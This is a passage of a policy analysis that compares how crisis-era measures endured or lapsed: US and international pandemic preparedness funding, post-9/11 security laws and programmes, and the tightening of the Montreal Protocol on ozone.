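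COVID-19 brought far larger supplements but hardly changed the regular budget. The appropriation for PHEP, the main federal grant for state preparedness, rose 9 per cent, from $675 million in 2020 to $735 million in 2026. Prices rose by more than 20 per cent over the same period, so the grant had less purchasing power in 2026 than in 2020.

The supplements were always temporary. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of COVID-era money that CDC administered, more than 15 times PHEP's annual appropriation. About $8.9 billion of this belonged to a programme supporting disease surveillance and laboratories, according to a report by McKillop and his co-authors for the Trust for America's Health. The regular budget line for the same kind of grant was $40 million in 2026. Courts blocked the terminations in the states that sued, and the litigation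 was unresolved at the end of the year.

The administration's position has some logic, since Congress had approved the money for a pandemic emergency and the emergency was over. But states had also used it for routine laboratory work and surveillance. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* argues that short-term supplements cannot sustain a workforce, because preparedness depends on local experts who train together for years. A state can buy equipment with a two-year grant, but using it to hire permanent epidemiologists would be risky. When the money runs out, the state may have to lay off the people who gained experience during the emergency.

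A standing reserve avoids part of this problem, because officials can draw on it without waiting for Congress. CDC has had one for infectious diseases since 2019. It received $25 million in 2026. For 2027, the House committee proposed $35 million and the president requested nothing. Both sums are small compared with the $1.1 billion that Congress eventually approved for Zika.

### After SARS and Ebola

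International preparedness has followed a similar pattern, but no legislature can compel other countries to pay. The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO's) binding rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. By the 1990s they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members asked for a revision in 1995, but the work moved slowly until SARS, a new coronavirus disease, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. China was slow to disclose the outbreak, which killed 774 people worldwide.

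WHO's members adopted new regulations in May 2005, less than two years after WHO declared SARS contained, and the regulations took effect in June 2007. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the disease. Kingdon's account fits this case well, because a proposal was already under discussion when the problem suddenly became urgent.

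The regulations have lasted, and governments have since amended them several times, though many countries were slow to comply. Countries were supposed to have the necessary laboratories, surveillance and response systems by June 2012, but the regulations came with no dedicated fund to help poorer ones build them. By late 2014 only 64 countries, about a third of the total, had told WHO that they met the standard, based on their own assessments.

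WHO's planned budget for outbreak and crisis response also fell, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. The financial crisis had strained its donors' budgets, and the 2009 influenza pandemic had turned out milder than many experts feared. Spending on emergencies varies with how many occur, so the fall does not reflect neglect alone. But it came just before the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people, and WHO's slow response drew severe criticism.

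After Ebola, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which ran from 2017 to 2021. It sold bonds to investors who would lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The conditions were strict, and the facility did not release the insurance money for COVID-19 until April 2020, when the virus had already reached most of the world. It paid poor countries about $196 million.

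In 2018, the WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel of political leaders and experts who report on whether the world is ready for a health emergency. In its first report, in September 2019, the Board criticized a "cycle of panic and neglect" and warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 emerged about three months later. The Board could publish warnings, but it had no money to distribute and no authority over governments.

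The Board's mandate ends in 2026, so it will have lasted about eight years. That is short compared with the international organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, although the Board would not have qualified for the study because it is an advisory panel. If another body takes over the monitoring, Peters and Hogwood would call the change succession. Otherwise, governments will lose an independent critic while they are still arguing about what to do after COVID-19.

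### The Pandemic Fund

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31.1 billion a year on preparedness, and that international funding fell short by about $10.5 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began work in September 2022 to help fill the gap. It gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

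Donors pledged about $2 billion over the Fund's first two years, against an estimated shortfall of about $21 billion. In the first round, countries applied for more than $2.5 billion and the Fund awarded $338 million. Comparing the pledges with the shortfall is a little unfair, because aid also reaches health systems through other channels, and the Fund's grants are meant to attract money from governments and development banks. But the Fund would have to grow several times over to close much of the gap by itself.

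Contributions to the Pandemic Fund are voluntary. A donor that declines to renew a pledge breaks no rule, so it doesn't have to explain itself as it would if it missed a treaty obligation. In 2024 the Fund sought another $2 billion, and by the end of October it had pledges for about half. The United States alone had offered up to $667 million, provided that Congress approved the money and other donors contributed enough. Because the Fund has so few large contributors, an election in one country can eliminate much of the money pledged.

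WHO has the same weakness on a larger scale. In January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, long WHO's biggest funder, would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO's members cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations usually survive when a powerful member leaves, so WHO probably will too, but with fewer staff to detect and respond to outbreaks.

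Donors also get little credit for success. When a laboratory stops an outbreak early, taxpayers in other countries may never hear of it. They benefit whether or not their own government contributed, so every government has some reason to let others pay. Prevention at home can also go unnoticed. In its report on the 2027 budget, the House Appropriations Committee observed that prevention often happens "without public notice" and urged CDC to publicise its successes. Publicity may help, but it is hard to show people an epidemic that was prevented.

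### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members decided on 1 December 2021, in the second year of COVID-19, to negotiate an agreement on pandemics. They set a deadline of May 2024 and missed it. WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, so for the last two years of talks the negotiators worked without the pressure that had brought them together. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already left the talks.

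The adopted text left out the hardest part, the detailed terms for sharing new germs and the vaccines, treatments and tests developed from them. Vaccine developers need quick access to samples and genetic data, which often come from poorer countries. Those countries waited many months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer ones bought up the early supply. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest to WHO at affordable prices.

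An annex has to specify how this exchange would work. Many developing countries want firm guarantees in return for sharing samples and data, while countries with large drug industries worry that strict conditions would slow research or keep companies from taking part. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, had still not finished the annex in November, and now have until May 2027. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until the annex is adopted, and 60 of them must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

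Even if negotiators meet the new deadline, the complete text will come almost five and a half years after the decision to negotiate. The revised Health Regulations were finished less than two years after SARS, but ten years after the original request. The earlier negotiators probably also had an easier task, since most of the new duties concerned reporting and national capacity. The annex would require agreement on who gets scarce medicines, and companies and governments can estimate what they would lose. Ordinary bargaining has returned, as one would expect from Lipscy's account of crises.

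The negotiations have continued for years after the emergency ended, and the members adopted most of the text with no votes against, so it would be wrong to call the effort a failure. But if a new pandemic began in early 2027, the Agreement would not yet have any legal force.

### How much preparedness is enough?

A falling budget is a sign of neglect only if the earlier budget was about right, and some critics doubt that it was. REPPARE, a research group based at the University of Leeds, has examined the evidence that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 used to argue for more spending. Its researchers argue that the rise in recorded outbreaks partly reflects better tests and reporting, and that the evidence does not establish that the danger is growing rapidly. They also question the estimates of what preparedness would cost. Preparedness can also compete with other health needs. Tuberculosis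 kills more than a million people every year, and a poor country that hires staff to watch for a hypothetical pandemic may have fewer to treat tuberculosis patients.

A country that buys better tests will find more outbreaks even if the number of outbreaks stays the same, so a rise in recorded outbreaks may not mean that the risk is rising. If the risk is not rising, a government that spends heavily after an outbreak and then cuts back may be correcting an overreaction. But preparedness is still worth funding if the present risk is high enough, even if it is not rising.

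Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has roughly a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any year. The International Monetary Fund projected in January 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. A 2 per cent annual chance of a loss that size equals an expected loss of about $276 billion a year. On these figures, spending $31.1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it prevented about 11 per cent of the expected loss, before counting any lives saved.

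Both inputs to this rough calculation are uncertain. The chance is estimated from historical records that are patchy for earlier centuries, and much of the economic loss came from lockdowns and people's own caution, which better laboratories might not have prevented. The main question is whether preparedness spending can reduce the damage by that much.

Evidence from COVID-19 on whether preparedness saves lives is mixed. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness, ranked the United States first in 2019, and more than a million Americans then died of the disease. Critics took this as evidence that the index, or preparedness itself, was worth little. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues replied in 2023 that such comparisons were misleading because some countries undercounted their COVID-19 deaths and older populations were at greater risk. After adjusting for both,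 they found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Some of the team worked for an organisation that helps produce the index. Better-prepared countries may also differ in ways that the adjustment did not capture.

The question is even harder to answer for PHEP and HPP because the federal government does not know which capabilities the money has produced. GAO recommended that the health department start collecting this information, and the department agreed. Until it has the information, neither the supporters who say $735 million is too little for PHEP nor the White House, which says HPP's grants are wasted, can show that they are right.

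## Which measures adopted after September 11 lasted?

PHEP and HPP were a small part of what governments set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States also created a cabinet department, took over airport screening, authorised a war with no end date and widened its surveillance powers. The UN Security Council ordered every country to change its laws on terrorism. Because all these measures followed the same event, their legal form probably partly explains why some lasted longer than others.

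| US measure | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration (2001) | Statute, no end date | Operating |
| Department of Homeland Security (2002) | Statute, no end date | Operating |
| Authorisation of military force (2001) | Statute, no end date | In force |
| 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act (2001) | Sunset clause | 14 permanent, 2 lapsed in 2020 |
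| Chemical plant security programme (2007) | Sunset clause | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| Section 702 foreign surveillance (2008) | Sunset clause | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |
| State homeland security grants | Annual appropriation | About a fifth of the 2004 amount by 2025 |
| Removal of shoes at airports (2006 for all passengers) | Agency rule | Ended in July 2025 |

### Public worry

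The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Days before the attacks, fewer than 0.5 per cent named terrorism. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) puts the share at 46 per cent in October 2001, 19 per cent in September 2002, 11 per cent in September 2006 and 1 per cent in August 2010. By August 2026 the share was below 1 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

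These figures imply a half-life of about nine months in the first year and about five years over the next four years. Attention to songs and films shows a similar fast and then slow decline. After 2006 the decline sped up again, and Gallup suggests that worries about the economy were displacing most other issues. The share rose briefly to 8 per cent in January 2010, after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, and to 4 per cent in September 2014. Gallup linked such spikes to new threats.

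Poll answers change if the pollster mentions terrorism first. Gallup's *Terrorism*, a collection of its polls, includes a question about whether people worry that they or a relative will become a victim. In early October 2001, 59 per cent were very or somewhat worried. The figure fell to 35 per cent by late November and was 36 per cent in August 2021, after ranging between 28 and 51 per cent over the two decades. It had been 24 per cent in April 2000, so most of the surge in worry disappeared within two months, but the rest remained after 20 years. The April 2000 figure may be too low a baseline, though, because 42 per cent were worried in 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing.

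The two questions measure different things. Respondents can name only one top problem, so a recession pushes terrorism down the list even if nobody feels safer. Politicians may find few voters thinking about terrorism when they propose spending on counterterrorism, but many still uneasy when they propose abolishing a security measure.

### Agencies and powers with no end date

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001 to take over airport screening from the airlines' contractors. The Department of Homeland Security followed a year later and absorbed the TSA and 21 other agencies or parts of agencies. A commission had proposed a similar agency in early 2001, so a solution existed before the problem became urgent, as Kingdon would expect. By the time the department opened in March 2003, the share of Americans naming terrorism as the top problem had already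 fallen by more than half.

The Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) still exist, but their survival is weaker evidence of lasting concern about terrorism than it seems. The department includes the Coast Guard, customs, immigration enforcement and disaster relief, which the country would need anyway. In July 2025 Congress gave it about $165 billion on top of its regular budget, mostly for border and immigration enforcement. This fits Wallander's argument that institutions are more likely to outlast a threat when their assets serve other purposes. Airport screening predates 2001, and someone else would do it if the TSA didn't exist.

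Even a permanent agency such as the TSA depends on annual funding. During a partial government shutdown in March 2026, some TSA officers worked without pay, others quit, and President Trump sent immigration agents to airports. But nobody had to vote to keep the agency in existence, and it continued after funding resumed.

The authorisation for use of military force, which Congress passed three days after the attacks, has lasted without needing renewal because it has no end date. In about 60 words, it lets the president use force against those who planned or aided the attacks and those who harboured them. It sets no geographical limit, and presidents have used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, including Islamic State.

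Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, calls the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force the central legal authority for American operations against terrorist organisations over 25 years. He argues that it has become less important because the United States now holds few detainees, some of the threats have weakened, presidents claim more power to act under the Constitution alone, and Congress has supported the fight against terrorists through other laws. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations stretched the law beyond any reasonable reading. If Goldsmith is right about the president's other sources of authority, repeal would restrain future presidents less than its supporters hope.

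In December 2025 Congress repealed the 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq, more than 20 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell. That law named one enemy, which no longer existed. The 2001 authorisation, passed after September 11, has no point at which everyone would agree that its purpose is complete.

### What the sunset clauses did

The PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed in October 2001, made it easier for investigators to monitor suspects and obtain records. Congress worried about abuse, so it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in March 2006.

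Congress kept end dates on the other two provisions. One allowed "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed both several times, together with a 2004 provision on suspects who act alone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had used the records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 Congress renewed the provisions on the condition that this bulk collection end. All three lapsed in March 2020, after a dispute over the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser and a veto threat from President Trump. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

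Judging by this record, a sunset clause seldom ends a power the first time it comes up for renewal. But supporters then need critics' votes to renew it, and critics used that leverage to win the 2015 reform. By 2020, however, the vote was also affected by a dispute that had little to do with whether the powers worked.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lapsed, on 12 June 2026. It dates from 2008 and replaced part of a secret programme that President Bush began after the attacks. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, and it also picks up Americans' messages to them. Some members of both parties want agencies to obtain a warrant before searching for an American's messages. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), a three-year extension passed the House in April but stalled in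 the Senate. Democrats then withheld their votes in protest at Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and the House rejected a short extension on 11 June.

Before Section 702 lapsed, the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. A month later, Roll Call found that legislators had moved on to other business. One reason is that the collection had not stopped. A court approves it for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term even if the statute expires first (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees now want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. In November the administration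 also asked Congress to restore it, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that legislators had not decided by the 18th whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

A sunset clause puts pressure on legislators only if something they value ends on the expiry date. The grace period protects investigations from sudden interruption, but it also let Congress miss its deadline with few immediate consequences.

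The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had no such protection. Under this programme, which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security identified plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. About 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk in 2023. They had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

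In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that opponents blocked the bill in the Senate just before the summer recess, and the programme expired on 28 July. Senator Rand Paul objected that it burdened business and duplicated other rules. A 2021 GAO review partly supported his claim of duplication. It found that six of the eight other federal programmes it examined overlapped with CFATS, although it also found facilities that CFATS did not cover.

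One senator can delay a bill that Senate leaders want to pass quickly by unanimous agreement. The leaders could still have made time for an ordinary vote, but three years later they had not. Almost no one in the House openly opposed the programme, but too few senators were determined to save it. If its statute had been permanent, the programme would have survived this lack of interest, because Congress would have had to act to end it.

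GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes what happened after the programme lapsed. Plants can keep their fences and guards, but nobody can require them to. Plants also cannot check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, which is closed to private companies. The programme had been continuously checking about 500,000 people when it lapsed. In fiscal year 2024, 214 federal staff worked on chemical security, filling 96 per cent of authorised posts, but the number of staff fell to 52 in 2025 during wider cuts. GAO recommended a voluntary vetting scheme, but the responsible agency declined. The agency has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review.

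Congress renewed most of the PATRIOT Act provisions in 2006 and let others lapse after 2020. Fading public attention alone does not explain the lapses, because Congress also renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, when very few Americans named terrorism as the main problem. Each lapse involved a blocked vote in a chamber where most members probably favoured some kind of renewal.

### Grants and shoes

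The main programme of homeland security grants to states received about $1.7 billion in 2004 and $373.5 million in 2025. The half-life of its funding was about ten years, or seven after adjusting for inflation, much shorter than PHEP's. Funding fell unevenly. It was still above $800 million in 2010, but Congress had cut it to $294 million by 2012. Legislators were trying to reduce the deficit and complained that states had not spent billions of dollars from earlier grants. The federal disaster agency that ran the grants could not show what they had achieved, a weakness the health grants shared.

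The rule on shoes was much cheaper for the government, and it lasted longer than one might expect. In December 2001 Richard Reid, a British follower of al-Qaeda, tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, but passengers and crew overpowered him. Screeners then began asking some travellers to take off their shoes. The TSA did not require it of everyone until August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, although that plot did not involve shoes.

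The TSA then loosened the rule one group at a time. In 2011 it began to exempt young children and members of PreCheck, a scheme for travellers who pay for a background check, and in 2012 it exempted people over 75. On 8 July 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security ended the general requirement after almost 19 years, citing better scanners and other layers of security. Screeners can still ask passengers to remove their shoes if an alarm goes off.

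Ending the rule that airline passengers remove their shoes did not require legislation, so its legal form cannot explain why it lasted. Officials probably kept it because they feared blame. Dropping it would save each passenger a few seconds and earn officials little thanks, but they would face severe criticism if a shoe bomb later got through. New scanners and background checks gave them a reason to change the rule without saying it had been unnecessary.

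### The Security Council's orders

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all members. The Council had normally used this power against a particular country or conflict, but the new resolution applied everywhere and had no end date. Though it did not define terrorism, it required states to make funding terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny them safe haven, bring them to justice and tighten controls on borders and travel documents. It also called on states to share information and join the existing treaties on terrorism.

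The Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all 15 Security Council members, monitors Resolution 1373. It asked every state for a report within 90 days, and by 2003 all of them had sent at least one. In later rounds, more reports were late and more states complained about the paperwork. In 2004 the Council gave the committee a professional staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which now studies each country's laws and practices and visits with the government's consent. The staff have visited more than 100 states. The committee can recommend changes and help find technical assistance, but it cannot punish a state that ignores it.

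Laws and treaties are better evidence of compliance than governments' own reports. Membership in the 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism has grown from four states on the day of the attacks to about 190 now. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 governments that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws by 2012. Most governments therefore did more than report, though these figures don't show whether they enforced the measures they adopted.

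Some of this was due to the Financial Action Task Force, which leading economies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which added terrorist financing to its work in October 2001. It assesses countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, although listed countries may have had other problems that deterred investors. Governments that stop complying therefore risk losing foreign capital, whereas the UN committee has no comparable penalty.

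In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76 per cent of the countries it assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many struggled to investigate cases or seize assets. Some compliance also did harm. Human Rights Watch found that many of the new laws defined terrorism so broadly that governments could prosecute peaceful critics. Because countries had not agreed on a definition of terrorism, a government could use the same law to comply with the resolution and to jail its opponents.

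Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extended the method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. States must make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire these weapons, secure dangerous materials and control exports. These duties have no end date. The Council set up a committee to monitor them for two years and has since extended its mandate until November 2032. More than 180 states have sent a first report. Many have less reason to go further, because a country with no nuclear industry and few customs officers may see export controls as a rich country's priority.

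President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Months earlier, Spanish forces had stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because they had no legal ground to seize the cargo. The initiative's eleven founding states drew up principles for intercepting shipments of weapons and related materials within existing law. It is not binding and has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Members hold exercises, and the United States has signed agreements that speed up permission to board ships registered in Panama, Liberia and other countries with many registered merchant ships.

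More than 100 states have endorsed the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which held its 20th anniversary meeting in South Korea in 2023. Endorsement requires so little of a state that the number of endorsements is almost no evidence of cooperation at sea. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have become more or less common. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. American officials credited the initiative, but critics replied that the countries involved would have cooperated without it.

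### Did the spending outlive its justification?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue that much American counterterrorism spending cannot be justified by the danger. *Fear Is the Health of the State* (Cato Unbound, 2018), which draws on their work, reports that extra domestic spending since 2001 had passed $1 trillion by 2018. An American's chance of being killed by a terrorist in the United States has been about 1 in 40 million a year over that period, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

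Those two numbers alone prove little, because the spending might be the reason so few people died. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart therefore asked how many attacks would have to be on their way each year for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = annual cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They put the extra cost at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45 per cent of the risk, which they considered generous. If each attack caused $100 million of damage, as a car bomb in a crowded square might, the spending would break even only if there would otherwise be about 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day (75,000 / (100 × 0.45)).

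The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each attack costs $200 billion, roughly the cost of September 11 on some estimates, the spending breaks even at five such attacks every six years. If a nuclear bomb in a large city costs $5 trillion, one every 30 years would be enough. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear attack on America within a decade more likely than not if policy did not change. Someone who shared that view could defend the whole budget. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is far smaller, and most of the money went on things that would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. The risk of a nuclear attack is a much better reason to secure nuclear material than to screen airline passengers.

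Security spending may also be worthwhile if it calms people. After the attacks many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Screening that brought passengers back would have saved lives even if it never caught a terrorist. But Garrick Blalock and colleagues found in 2007 that the new baggage checks reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent, and some of those people presumably drove.

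Evidence on whether the measures reassured the public is also mixed. In a Cato Institute paper, Mueller and Stewart found no notable change in fear of terrorism in the 15 years after 2001. Answers to Gallup's question about becoming a victim are consistent with this if the first two months are excluded. In a separate poll, the Chicago Council (2022) recorded its lowest levels of concern about international terrorism between 2020 and 2022, and it thought Americans seemed to consider the post-2001 policies effective.

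Mueller and Stewart believe that this persistent fear keeps the measures in place, and that officials respond to the public's fear more than they create it. That could explain the shoe rule, but not why Congress cut the state grants by about four fifths while worry stayed roughly level, or why it let the chemical programme expire.

Measures with the same origin can differ enormously in value and still last. Strengthened cockpit doors and armed air marshals, both meant to prevent hijackings, have lasted. Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, well below what American regulators usually accept, while the marshals cost about $180 million.

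The watchlist checks at chemical plants did not last, although they cost the government only about $500,000 a year, or $4 million over eight years. CISA (2023), which ran them, said they had identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism, at a cost of less than $400,000 each. Those people may not have been planning attacks, so the checks may have prevented nothing, and the plants also had costs of their own. But the checks would have had to prevent very little to justify $500,000 a year, and they ended without anyone having weighed their benefits against that cost.

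## Why did the ozone agreement grow stronger?

The American chemical security programme ended because the Senate did not renew it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, needs no renewal, and governments have repeatedly made it stricter. It began as a promise to halve the use of a few chemicals. Governments have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They have also extended the treaty to gases that do not harm ozone.

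### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The ozone layer lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Without it, people would suffer more skin cancer and cataracts, and crops and sea life would be damaged. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and not very toxic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that this stability lets CFCs drift upwards intact until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy an ozone molecule and emerge unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of molecules.

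Americans bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosols that used CFCs. Public interest then faded, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict, while other uses of CFCs kept growing. Forecasts of ozone loss also became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it projected only 2 to 4 per cent. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which calls for cooperation on research and monitoring but does not require any cuts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

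Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Talks on binding cuts began in December 1986, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the following September.

### Did the ozone hole drive the bargain?

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that fear of the ozone hole did not drive governments to sign. He wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists could not yet explain it. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, scientists sent research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile and found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was low.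 They did not announce these results until two weeks after the signing.

The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole influenced the talks even though the delegates avoided discussing it. In her account, the hole was a warning shot that fell short of global catastrophe but made a large and sudden future loss of ozone believable. This strengthened the case for acting before the science was complete.

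The treaty's timing doesn't prove that the ozone hole led to it, because there was other pressure too. An environmental group had sued the US government to make it decide whether to regulate CFCs further, so American companies already faced possible new rules at home.

The hole probably explains how quickly governments tightened the agreement after 1987 better than it explains the original deal. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere. Two years later, governments agreed to end their use of CFCs, which they had previously agreed only to halve.

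### How governments kept tightening the treaty

The first cuts were modest. Richer countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could wait ten years. Halving emissions would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. But the low initial demands made it easier for reluctant governments to join, and the treaty's procedures for setting stricter limits then applied to them.

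| Year | Meeting | Main changes (dates are for richer countries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Halve CFCs by 1999 and freeze halons |
| 1990 | London | End CFCs by 2000, add more chemicals, create the Multilateral Fund |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | End CFCs by 1996, add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, adopt the non-compliance procedure |
| 2007 | Montreal | Bring forward the end of HCFCs |
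| 2016 | Kigali | Cut HFCs in stages |

HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs, do less damage to ozone than CFCs do. HFCs, which replaced many HCFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments therefore used the treaty to regulate chemicals that it had encouraged companies to adopt.

The adjustment clause lets the parties tighten existing obligations without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. A government proposes a stricter limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the secretariat circulates the text at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most developing countries voting and most richer ones voting. The new limit binds every party about six months after the official notice, including any that voted against it.

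In practice the parties have always reached consensus. The secretariat's head said in July 2026 that a vote on any matter would be the first under the Protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The voting clause may still affect negotiations, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

Adding a chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs took effect in 2019. 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it a decade after its adoption, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). If every stricter deadline for CFCs had needed ratification, some countries would probably have stayed under the old limits for years.

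Debre and Dijkstra's doubts about flexible treaties are consistent with the ozone case, because they studied whether organisations lasted, not whether obligations became stricter. Governments can also use flexibility to weaken an agreement, so the effect of flexibility depends on what they want.

The treaty requires the parties to reassess its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers atmospheric science and another effects on health and the environment. A third, on technology and economics, advises whether industry can replace a chemical in each of its uses, and at what cost. It has more than 150 unpaid experts and writes up to 18 reports a year. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave this technical work much of the credit for later cuts. Many of the panel's experts came from companies that used the chemicals, so they could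 test an industry's claim that it had no alternative. But they might also have favoured technologies their employers sold.

### The costs of staying out and of cheating

A country that stayed outside the treaty could have attracted manufacturers that wanted to keep using CFCs. To prevent this, the treaty required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. It also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Each new member left non-members with fewer countries to trade with, which made staying out more costly. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules made membership self-reinforcing. The rules also raised the exit cost, which is what a country loses by leaving. Members can legally withdraw with a year's notice, but none has done so.

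Trade restrictions alone might not have persuaded poorer countries, which had contributed little to the problem. China and India wanted help with the cost of switching, and both joined after governments created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. The Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying, which can include the new machinery and training a refrigerator factory needs to stop using CFCs. Developing and richer countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves projects.

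Unlike pledges to the Pandemic Fund, richer countries' contributions to the Multilateral Fund follow the scale used for UN dues, and the parties agree a new total every three years. This regular schedule makes governments reconsider how much to contribute even when ozone is not in the news, though it does not guarantee generous funding.

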